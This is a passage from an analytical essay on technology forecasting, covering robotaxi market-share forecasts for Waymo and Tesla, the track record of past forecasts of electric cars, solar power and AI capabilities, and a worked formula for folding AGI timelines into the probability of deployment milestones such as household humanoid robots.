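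Mayland's forecasts depend heavily on which year the 0.27% baseline describes. According to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), Waymo tripled its rides in 2025 to 15 million. Using the institute's estimate of total trips, Waymo's share was about 0.3% in 2025 and 0.1% in 2024, so 0.27% fits 2025 much better. Counting from 2025 removes one doubling and halves Mayland's forecasts to 1.1% and 8.6%. A Goldman Sachs forecast supports the lower figure for 2030. It projects that the American robotaxi fleet will grow from about 1,500 vehicles to 35,000 in 2030, nearly doubling every year from 2025, and capture about 8% of the market.

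Mayland's calculations also leave out the flattening of the S-curve. If robotaxis eventually provide all ride-hailing trips, a logistic curve with the same start and early growth reaches 14.8% in 2030 instead of 17.3%. A lower ceiling would reduce the 2030 share more. TD Securities' *Autonomous Vehicles* argues that for some years the best mix in a given market will be 10% to 20% robotaxis, because demand varies so much during the day. Robotaxis needed only at the busiest hours would stand idle for the rest of the day, whereas human drivers can go home. With a ceiling of 20%, a logistic curve with the same start and early growth reaches only 9.3% in 2030.

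As a last step, Mayland did a *pre-mortem*, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. His forecasts could be too low if regulators were permissive and Elon Musk turned many existing Teslas into robotaxis at once, or too high if an accident led to a regulatory backlash. A single year without growth would halve both forecasts.

A mild version of the backlash came in November 2026. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). Waymo still carries passengers on city streets, so the suspension amounts to much less than a year of lost growth, but long trips are slower.

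### Why most experts expected more

Mayland suspected that the experts assumed rapid progress in AI would bring rapid deployment of driverless cars. In his view, AI capability builds up quickly but is put to use slowly. He expects robotaxis to eventually take over nearly the whole market, but companies first have to expand city by city, satisfy one regulator after another, and fund and build the cars.

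Murphy and colleagues report that panelists with high forecasts gave written reasons specific to robotaxis, beyond general optimism about AI. These panelists considered the main technical problem solved, since Waymo was already carrying the public and had far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. They expected more driving to produce more data, which would make the cars safer and speed up expansion. Some thought robotaxis would become cheaper than human drivers. One panelist noted that Waymo had grown about 8.5-fold between March 2024 and March 2025, a rate that could make a forecast of tripling look cautious.

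Another panelist with a high forecast began from Waymo's fleet of 1,500 cars and its plan for 3,500 by 2026. If the fleet kept growing at that rate, it would reach 8,200 cars at the end of 2027 and 104,000 at the end of 2030, or 1.4% and 18% of trips. The 2027 share is lower than Mayland's forecast, and the 2030 share is about the same. The panelist then raised the estimate, mainly because Tesla might succeed too and deploy five times as many cars as Waymo.

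Panelists with low forecasts doubted that success in Phoenix would carry over to Boston or New York. One argued that Waymo had to tune its system for each region, down to individual intersections, so growth would be linear. Others mentioned snow, opposition from drivers, and fares 30% to 40% above those of Uber and Lyft.

Some of these objections have since weakened. Waymo operated in 15 American cities by late 2026, including Denver, where it snows. The price gap had also closed on at least one route. In *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026), the San Antonio television station KSAT compared trips to the airport and found that Waymo and Uber both cost about $24. But the Waymo took 31 minutes, about twice the usual driving time, because it avoided the freeway. Most of the people KSAT asked said they would choose a human driver if the price was the same and the trip was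 faster.

### Should AGI timelines have mattered?

In the same interview, Mayland gave an 80% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. He said he took AGI timelines into account because he saw a good chance of extremely powerful AI by then. He did not mention AGI when explaining his robotaxi forecast.

Part of the difference is reasonable, because his robotaxi forecasts end in 2030 and the median LEAP expert does not expect AGI until 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. A robotaxi service also needs cars, depots and permits, unlike a purely intellectual product such as a mathematical proof.

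He was also giving medians, which unlikely events hardly affect. Suppose a forecaster puts the 2030 median at 17.3% and the chance of a share above 50% at 2%, then adds a 5% chance that AGI arrives early and pushes the share above 50%. (The 2% and 5% are invented for illustration.) The median rises only to the old 53rd percentile, but the chance of a share above 50% rises from 2% to about 7%. Leaving out AGI is therefore a small error for the question LEAP asked but a large one for a question about an extreme outcome. A robotaxi forecast for 2040 would certainly need an AGI timeline.

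The battery comparison may also overstate how much of the necessary capability already exists. Waymo lost access to California's freeways because its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, and it had earlier paused service in San Antonio after a car entered floodwater. Better AI might prevent such mistakes and so reduce the regulatory delay.

LEAP's members seem to treat AI progress and robotaxi use as separate matters. On average, the public expected 26% of panelists to describe AI progress by 2030 as "rapid", and the experts expected 23%. Yet the public's median forecast for robotaxis in 2030 was much lower than the experts'.

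### A history of early promises

Many panelists were wary because companies had been wrong about driverless cars before. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing service with fully autonomous cars by 2021. In 2018 Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, which it said could provide a million trips a day. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of this happened on time. Ford closed its driverless car venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

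Outside forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2017 the research group RethinkX predicted that shared driverless electric cars would make up 60% of American vehicles by 2030 (Electric Cars Report, 2017). Another forecast that year was that such cars would cover about a quarter of all miles driven in the United States by 2030 (METRO Magazine, *By 2030, 25% of miles driven in U.S*, 2017).

A forecast about a first launch could still be correct. Good Judgment (2018) asked forecasters whether Waymo would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018, and the question resolved Yes. Eight years later, robotaxis provide roughly 0.5% to 1% of ride-hailing trips.

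By 2023 expectations had fallen. S&P Global Mobility predicted that driverless cars would not be in widespread use for at least another decade. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reported that industry experts' expected adoption dates had slipped by one to two years since the firm's 2023 survey.

These failures are a good reason to distrust the dates companies announce, but they are weaker evidence about how fast a service will grow once it has paying customers. Waymo already had paying customers by 2025, so its ride numbers were better evidence about its growth than Musk's record of missed deadlines.

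### Robotaxis in late 2026

| Date | Waymo's paid rides a week | Approximate share of US ride-hailing trips |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 0.05% |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 0.3% |
| February 2026 | 400,000 | 0.4% |
| November 2026 | 500,000 | 0.5% |

The first figure comes from UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* and the last from InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. The shares are based on the assumption that Americans still take 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day. If the total has grown, the recent shares are slightly too high.

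Rides increased fivefold in the first 11 months and only twofold in the next 19. The slowdown may be smaller than it looks, because Waymo usually reports that it has passed a round number, and it had already announced the 500,000 figure earlier in 2026. Waymo also keeps its fleet size secret, so Mayland was right to worry about how openly companies would report. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) uses Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleets to raise the possibility of 4 million trips a month, or about 920,000 a week, which would be 1% of the market.

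New Market Pitch's *Autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo aimed for a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. Mayland's path requires almost exactly that rate for 2026, while the experts' path requires about 2.3 million rides a week. If the true figure is close to 500,000, it matches the corrected version of Mayland's calculation, which starts from 2025.

A lack of money has not yet held Waymo back. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October. But the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Hong (2026) calculates in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that this is a loss of about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. The division's revenue grew by only 8% in a year, though it contains other businesses, so this does not show how fast Waymo itself is growing. Waymo's expansion still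 depends on investors.

Tesla is growing faster from a smaller base. It launched its robotaxi service in June 2025 and had 42 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless cars in late May 2026. By November 10 it had 1,302 on the register, five more than Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). The total included hundreds of Cybercabs, two-seat cars without a steering wheel or pedals.

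Registration only allows a car to operate. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reports that riders had seen 518 of the registered Cybercabs, fewer than half. Tesla said in December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. But Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla's total may include miles driven with a human supervisor, which might not count as Level 4.

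Tesla's registered Texas fleet had about 1,840 cars, including both Cybercabs and Model Ys, by the end of November. Each Waymo car gave about 24 rides a day in 2025. If every car in Tesla's fleet did the same, the company would add about 0.3 percentage points to the robotaxi share. Uber plans to have 700 robotaxis on its app by the end of 2026 and 2,000 a year later, which would add about another 0.3 points.

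Given these numbers, the lower forecasts for 2027 look much more likely to be accurate. To provide 7.3% of trips in 2027, robotaxis would have to average about 7 million rides a week, 14 times Waymo's latest reported figure. The median expert also gave a 75% chance that the share would exceed 2.3%, which now looks much too confident.

Even Mayland's forecast of 2.2% requires an average of 2.1 million rides a week. InsideEVs reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At 24 rides a day each, they would provide 3.5% of trips by December, though much less over the full year. His forecast is still possible if Waymo keeps to its plan and Tesla puts most of its registered cars into service, but 1% to 2% seems more likely.

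The 2030 forecasts are harder to judge. If Waymo's rides doubled every year from November 2026, its share would be about 6% by the middle of 2030, closer to the superforecasters' 8% than to Mayland's 17.3% or the experts' 20%. Tesla could still raise the total to the higher forecasts. It plans a new building at its Berlin plant to make up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Serving 17.3% of today's trips would take only about 98,000 cars.

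## How accurate forecasts of technology deployment have been

The robotaxi forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are still open, but many older forecasts about new technology have resolved. Forecasters have often expected new products to sell faster than they did and AI to improve more slowly than it did. Both patterns have large exceptions, and the most important is solar power.

### Electric and driverless cars, 2016 to 2018

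In 2016 Good Judgment and two researchers at the Wharton School, Rahul Kapoor and John Paul MacDuffie, ran a challenge on an open forecasting website with 13 questions about electric and autonomous vehicles. They ran a second challenge with 17 questions from July 2017 to August 2018. Each challenge attracted more than 1,500 forecasters, who could revise their answers until a question closed. The table shows how the crowd's probability changed on nine of the 30 questions.

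| Question | Early forecast | Later forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicle sales in China reach 500,000 in 2016 | 80% | 7% | Yes (507,000) |
| Toyota sells over 750 Mirai fuel-cell cars in the US in 2016 | 54% | 1% | Yes |
| One of three luxury electric car startups takes orders in 2016 | 30% | 1% | Yes |
| Average battery cost falls below $300 per kWh in 2016 | 55% | 87% | Yes ($282) |
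| Tesla delivers over 80,000 cars in 2016 | 85% | 15–25% | No |
| Germans register over 6,000 electric cars in the third quarter of 2016 | 65% | 1% | No (3,321) |
| Waymo opens a driverless service to the public before July 2018 | 75% | 15% | Yes |
| General Motors tests an autonomous car in New York before April 2018 | 70% | 0% | No |
| A major carmaker sets a date for selling only electric or hybrid cars by July 2018 | 70% | 0% | No |

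The crowd's first forecasts were usually too optimistic. In the second challenge, according to Good Judgment, eight of the nine questions about electric vehicles ended at "No" or at the lowest available answer. Forecasters at first saw a nearly 90% chance that Tesla would deliver between 50,000 and 200,000 Model 3 cars before July 2018, but it delivered 28,386. Tesla had encouraged them by setting a target of 100,000 to 200,000 for the second half of 2017 alone. Forecasters also expected General Motors to sell 10,000 to 20,000 Chevrolet Bolts in the first half of 2018, but it sold 7,858.

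Some of the events happened soon after the deadline. The crowd was at first almost certain that Tesla would announce a Chinese factory before July 1, 2018, and Tesla announced one on July 10. Google had not announced public tests of its driverless cars by the question's deadline at the end of 2016, but it announced them the following April. A "No" on a question with a short deadline is therefore weak evidence that the event will never happen.

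The crowd's lowest probabilities were not very reliable either. On at least 12 yes-or-no questions in the two challenges, the forecast fell to 7% or less at some point. Three of those events happened anyway: the Chinese sales, the Mirai sales and the startup's orders. Forecasts are *calibrated* if events given a 7% chance happen about 7% of the time, so calibrated forecasts would have produced at most about one such surprise in 12. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasts would produce three or more surprises only about 5% of the time. Several of the other nine forecasts reached zero only when time had almost run out, which takes no skill.

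The surprises had different causes. In China, a scandal over false subsidy claims had made forecasters distrust the sales figures, but the government kept subsidizing purchases and building charging stations. Sales of the Mirai depended on how quickly California opened hydrogen stations, and forecasters raised their odds from 1% to 100% in about six weeks when sales picked up. The startup only had to accept $2,500 deposits, without promising when it would build the cars. Waymo's service counted even though only members of its Early Rider program could use it, and a Waymo employee could be in the car as long as they were not in the driver's seat. Forecasters who doubted that the general public would be able to hail a driverless car by July 2018 were nearly right.

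Battery costs were easier to predict. They had fallen by about 14% a year since 2007, which implied about $300 per kilowatt-hour in 2016. For 2017, most forecasters expected another drop of 10% to 20%. The cost fell 16%, to $236.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The Wharton questions all had deadlines within about a year. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, has a longer record. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. Many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions held up well but that he was "a little too optimistic".

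In January 2018, Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He also predicted that no robot would be able to give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as washing them and getting them out of bed, before 2028. In mid-2026, he declared this prediction correct early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because he knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of these tasks. He did the same for his prediction that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo was in 15 cities in late 2026, so it would have to more than triple that number in 2027 to prove him wrong.

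Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so someone who expected nothing ever to change would also have a good record. He also predicted that some things would happen "by" a given year, which fails if the event comes late, and some of those predictions have been wrong. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and has conceded that this will not happen. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

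It is especially hard to grade Brooks's prediction that, before 2032, no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He does not count it, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck and because Waymo sometimes chooses a different stopping place from the one the passenger wants. His standard is a fair reading of what companies were promising in 2018. But LEAP counts Waymo's rides as driverless, and anyone interested in how people travel would probably do the same. By LEAP's standard, Brooks was too pessimistic, and this was one of his biggest errors about deployment.

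Brooks also missed a major success, the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, but this error isn't on his scorecard because he made no prediction about it. SpaceX had launched the rocket 46 times when he wrote his list and 582 times eight years later, so the total grew by about 37% a year. He calls this growth very surprising for such a complex technology.

Brooks remains doubtful about humanoid robots. He expects their hands to still be far less dexterous than human hands after 2036, and he thinks current walking models are unsafe to stand near. The chief executive of one humanoid company said the robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030. Brooks replies that no technology has ever spread that fast.

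### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of AI and forecasts of deployment might differ only because different people made them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reduces this problem because the same group answered both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the tournament between June and October 2022. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

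Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened, and draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
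| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid improvement in large language models drove all four outcomes, so they count as little more than one surprise. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

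The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The errors were larger for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 600,000 tonnes, 60 times the actual amount.

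Hydrogen has remained expensive. S&P Global's *Energy Transition, Renewables, Emissions, Carbon* put the cost of green hydrogen made in the Netherlands at €8.53 a kilogram in June 2026. This figure covers one country and one production method, so it is not directly comparable with the tournament's.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

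This result supports low probabilities for deployment milestones with near deadlines, since "no change" is usually a good forecast over two or three years. It is much less helpful for a deadline in 2040. The two rules also give different forecasts for a small, fast-growing industry. For humanoid production, the first predicts that output will stay at its current level, while the second predicts that it will keep doubling.

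### Solar power

Solar power is the main counterexample to the idea that forecasters are too optimistic about deployment, because experts and official agencies underestimated it for decades. According to Way (2022), the cost of solar panels has fallen by a factor of more than 1,000 since their first commercial use in 1958. The costs of solar power, wind power and batteries all fell by roughly 10% a year for several decades, a rate that halves costs in less than seven years.

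Way and his co-authors compared this record with 2,905 projections from the large energy models that governments use in climate policy. The projections had solar costs falling by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the cost of a $100 system would fall to $77 on the average projection, $54 at 6% a year and $20 at the actual rate.

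Forecasts of solar power installations were also too low. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, repeatedly projected that yearly installations would soon level off, but they kept rising.

One proposed cause is that modelers built limits into their models. Some capped how fast solar power could grow, and others set minimum costs, several of which proved too high when real costs fell below them. Another proposed cause is that many modelers did not make full use of the cost trend, although it had been steady for decades. The problem also extended beyond computer models. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, describes a study in which several forecasting methods generally predicted higher costs for energy technologies than those later observed.

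Forecasters were too pessimistic about solar power and too optimistic about green hydrogen. They could have forecast solar more accurately by trusting its long record of falling costs. Green hydrogen and carbon removal had no comparable record of large-scale production, so forecasters had to assume that their costs would soon begin a similar decline.

Household humanoids have a short record too. Like solar panels, they can be mass-produced and improved with each version, which is a reason for optimism about their price. But solar panels already produced usable electricity in 1980, whereas the usefulness of current humanoids is still in doubt.

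### What AI researchers expected

The longest record of AI capability forecasts comes from the surveys that Katja Grace began in 2016. She asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in about 2023, using the year by which the median researcher gave each milestone a 50% chance. By his count, six milestones came earlier than expected and six later. The researchers had correctly expected AI to write the history essay in 2023.

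Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones came early and none came late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Judges ruled that ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey, reached five of the milestones. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

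Some of the researchers' errors were about what AI could already do. In 2016 they correctly predicted that AI would beat top poker players in 2019, when a program called Pluribus did so. Yet in 2022 they expected AI to reach that level in 2027.

Alexander suggests that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, without working out a date. If people always say "six years", their predicted date gets one year later every year. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between no change, as if respondents had kept to the same date, and the six years expected if they had kept giving the same wait. This habit did little harm in 2016, but by 2022 AI was about to do several of the things that sounded moderately hard, so the same waiting times were far too long.

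The researchers did bring some dates forward. In 2016 they expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in 2051, and in 2022 they expected it in 2027.

People with better forecasting records made the same kind of error. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests in which the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They underestimated progress in both the 2021 contest and the one for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more. But in the 2022 tournament the experts came closer than the superforecasters, so neither group is consistently better. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

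AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a formula that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened before. Its forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on AI questions. The smaller margin could also mean that Metaculus asks harder questions about AI.

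### Do the two kinds of forecast err in opposite directions?

Some evidence suggests that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how fast people will use it. The best evidence is the 2022 tournament, in which the same people made both errors over the same period. The Wharton challenges also fit this pattern, apart from the surprises in China and elsewhere. A forecaster who accepted this view would raise their forecasts of AI capabilities and lower their forecasts of deployment.

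Such a difference may arise because a question about an AI benchmark resolves on the best result that any company achieves, so one unusually successful team is enough to produce a high score. Sales and installed capacity depend on thousands or millions of buyers, as well as suppliers and regulators. Forecasters will therefore tend to underestimate benchmark results if they imagine typical progress, and to overestimate total sales if they imagine the best product.

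Still, the evidence is too mixed for a general rule. Three cases of deployment grew faster than most forecasters expected: solar power, electric cars in China and Falcon 9 launches. The researchers in the 2016 survey erred about equally often in each direction. Nearly all the evidence that capability forecasts are too low comes from 2021 to 2025, when language models improved unusually fast.

The difference between software and physical machines may matter as much as the difference between capability and deployment. In a 2016 survey, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. This capability forecast was too optimistic, since ten years after the survey robots still folded laundry mainly in research settings. It is only one milestone, though, and the same researchers were also too optimistic about several video games, which are software.

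Reviews of older forecasts do not show a consistent bias either. In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues checked whether and when predicted events had happened. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

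Kott and Perconti (2018) reviewed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They had experts use published information to rate how well each forecast matched the technology armies actually had. The experts rated overall accuracy as quite high, but accuracy differed greatly between technologies that gather or process information and those that act physically.

The two reviews used different standards. Fye and colleagues can count a forecast as right about an event but wrong about its date. In the other review, an expert rating a description of 2020 may give credit for a weapon that exists but that few soldiers have. Neither method shows whether events given a 10% chance happened 10% of the time, because most old forecasts do not include probabilities.

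### How much the record can prove

Even when forecasters do give probabilities, testing low ones takes a lot of data. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 20 independent milestones, and none of them happens. If 5% was correct, the probability of this result is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If the true chance of each was 10%, it is

0.90²⁰ ≈ 12%.

The result favors the 5% forecast over a 10% forecast by only three to one. Distinguishing the two reliably would take roughly 150 independent questions, with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a correct 5% forecast and an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 10%. So far, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament have resolved across all subjects, and few of them concern the spread of a new product.

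Real questions are also rarely independent. One change in subsidies can decide a group of questions about electric cars, just as one advance in language models decided the tournament's AI questions. A hundred such questions may contain no more information than ten unrelated ones.

Very few of the scored forecasts were long-range. The Wharton questions covered a year or less, and the tournament's resolved questions covered about three years, while a forecast about household robots might cover ten or twenty. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, which will help show whether people who predict well over three years also do so over eight.

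The forecasts that people remember are a poor sample of all forecasts. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions by executives about driverless cars, and none of the 18 whose dates have passed came true. But those predictions became famous because they were bold, and the executives wanted to sell cars and impress investors. Cultured meat companies have a similar history of inflated projections. Correct but unexciting forecasts, such as the one that batteries would keep getting about 15% cheaper each year, get less attention. Pessimists' mistakes, such as giving solar power little chance in 2005, are also easy to overlook because they don't lead to visible failures like a cancelled product launch.

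## How AGI timelines enter the probability of a milestone

Most of the forecasts scored so far had deadlines only a few years away, which left AGI little time to change how many people bought a product. A forecast of household humanoids in 2045 is different, because AGI could arrive well before then and help companies design, build and sell robots faster. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the probability of the milestone with and without AGI, then weighting the two estimates by how likely each case is.

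### The formula

Let A stand for AGI arriving early enough to affect the milestone. By the law of total probability,

P(milestone) = P(milestone, given A) × P(A) + P(milestone, given not A) × P(not A).

"Early enough" needs a date. Even with AGI's help, companies need time to build factories and households need time to buy robots. The *deployment lag*, L, is the time between the arrival of AGI and the reaching of the milestone. For a deadline T, AGI therefore has to arrive by T − L. Let F(x) be the probability that AGI arrives by the end of year x, q the milestone's probability if AGI arrives by T − L, and p its probability otherwise. Then

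P = q × F(T − L) + p × (1 − F(T − L)),

which is the same as

P = p + (q − p) × F(T − L).

The AGI timeline affects the forecast only through F(T − L), and can change it by at most the difference between p and q.

Suppose that the lag is 8 years, p is 10% and q is 70% (all invented). For a tenth of US households to own a humanoid by the end of 2045, AGI has to arrive by the end of 2037 for the higher probability to apply. A forecaster who gives that a 70% chance gets

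0.70 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 52%,

while one who gives it 20% gets

0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 22%.

These two people agree about robots, but their forecasts differ by 30 percentage points. If they both thought the lag was 20 years, AGI would have had to arrive by the end of 2025 to affect the milestone. It had not, at least by demanding definitions, so F(2025) is zero and both would answer 10%.

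The deadline matters in the same way. The table uses the same 8-year lag, p and q, and assumes that the two forecasters give AGI a 95% and a 78% chance of arriving by 2092.

| Deadline | AGI must arrive by | Short timeline: F, then P | Long timeline: F, then P | Gap in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2022 | 0%, 10% | 0%, 10% | 0 points |
| 2045 | 2037 | 70%, 52% | 20%, 22% | 30 points |
| 2100 | 2092 | 95%, 67% | 78%, 57% | 10 points |

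AGI timelines matter most for forecasts of dates between 2030 and 2100. They make no difference to the forecast for 2030 and only a modest difference to the one for 2100, by which time both forecasters expect AGI to have existed for years.

Keeping p and q fixed isolates the effect of timelines but is unrealistic. A 10% chance by 2030 is far too high for a product that almost no home has. By 2100, robots would have had decades to spread without AGI, so p should be higher than 10%. If p were 50% and q 80%, the gap for 2100 would shrink to about 5 points.

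The formula also treats the lag as a strict cutoff, so the milestone's chance drops from 70% if AGI arrives in December 2037 to 10% if it arrives a month later. A finer calculation, again with invented figures, lowers the chance gradually as AGI arrives later.

| AGI arrives | Chance of the milestone by 2045 | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 85% | 35% | 5% |
| 2031–2037 | 55% | 35% | 15% |
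| 2038–2045 | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| After 2045 or never | 8% | 20% | 65% |

Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives 53% for the short timeline and 21% for the long one, almost the same as before. The simple formula is therefore good enough if q and p are sensible averages over the years they cover. It would be less accurate if most of a forecaster's probability for AGI fell close to T − L.

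### AGI timelines in late 2026

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. In late October 2026, about 1,800 forecasters expected "weakly general" AI, which has to pass the easier set of tests, in September 2027. About 1,900 expected the first general AI system in November 2030, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

To count as general, a single unified system must pass every test on a list. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, includes a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio, in which judges try to tell the system from a human. The list also includes robotics, which could make the definition harder to meet than remote office work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. But the tests do not cover long projects or new scientific ideas, so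 a system could pass them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

A year earlier, in October 2025, the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a median date of June 2033 and a 75% date of June 2045. Over the next twelve months, the median moved less than three years, while the 75% date moved almost nine. For a 2045 milestone with an 8-year lag, the change in the 75% date matters more, because F(2037) depends on how much probability lies beyond 2037.

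The LEAP panel expects AGI later and defines it more strictly, requiring AI to beat highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters considered AGI just as likely this century. Their median year if it happens was 2047, three years before the experts', so their implied chance of AGI by 2050 is slightly higher.

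The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. Its version of AGI is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was December 2030 (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2026). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved this median about a year and a half earlier. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

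The main reason for the November change was a report by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

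Others think the response went too far. AI Futures' forecasters had all said a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

These forecasts cannot go straight into the formula, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group explains that its forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. To get an unconditional F, a forecaster has to add the chance of a slowdown. If F(2037) is 90% without one and 20% with a long one, and a long slowdown has a 25% chance (all invented), then

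F(2037) = 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 ≈ 73%.

The milestone's chance by 2045 falls from 64% to 54%. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's own scenario, describes such a slowdown, in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation and not a prediction, but if AGI came as late as 2040 and the lag is 8 years, the milestone would arrive in 2048, three years too late.

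### Superforecasters in 2022

Four years earlier, superforecasters expected AGI much later. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes their answers in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One question was about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The tournament's experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%.

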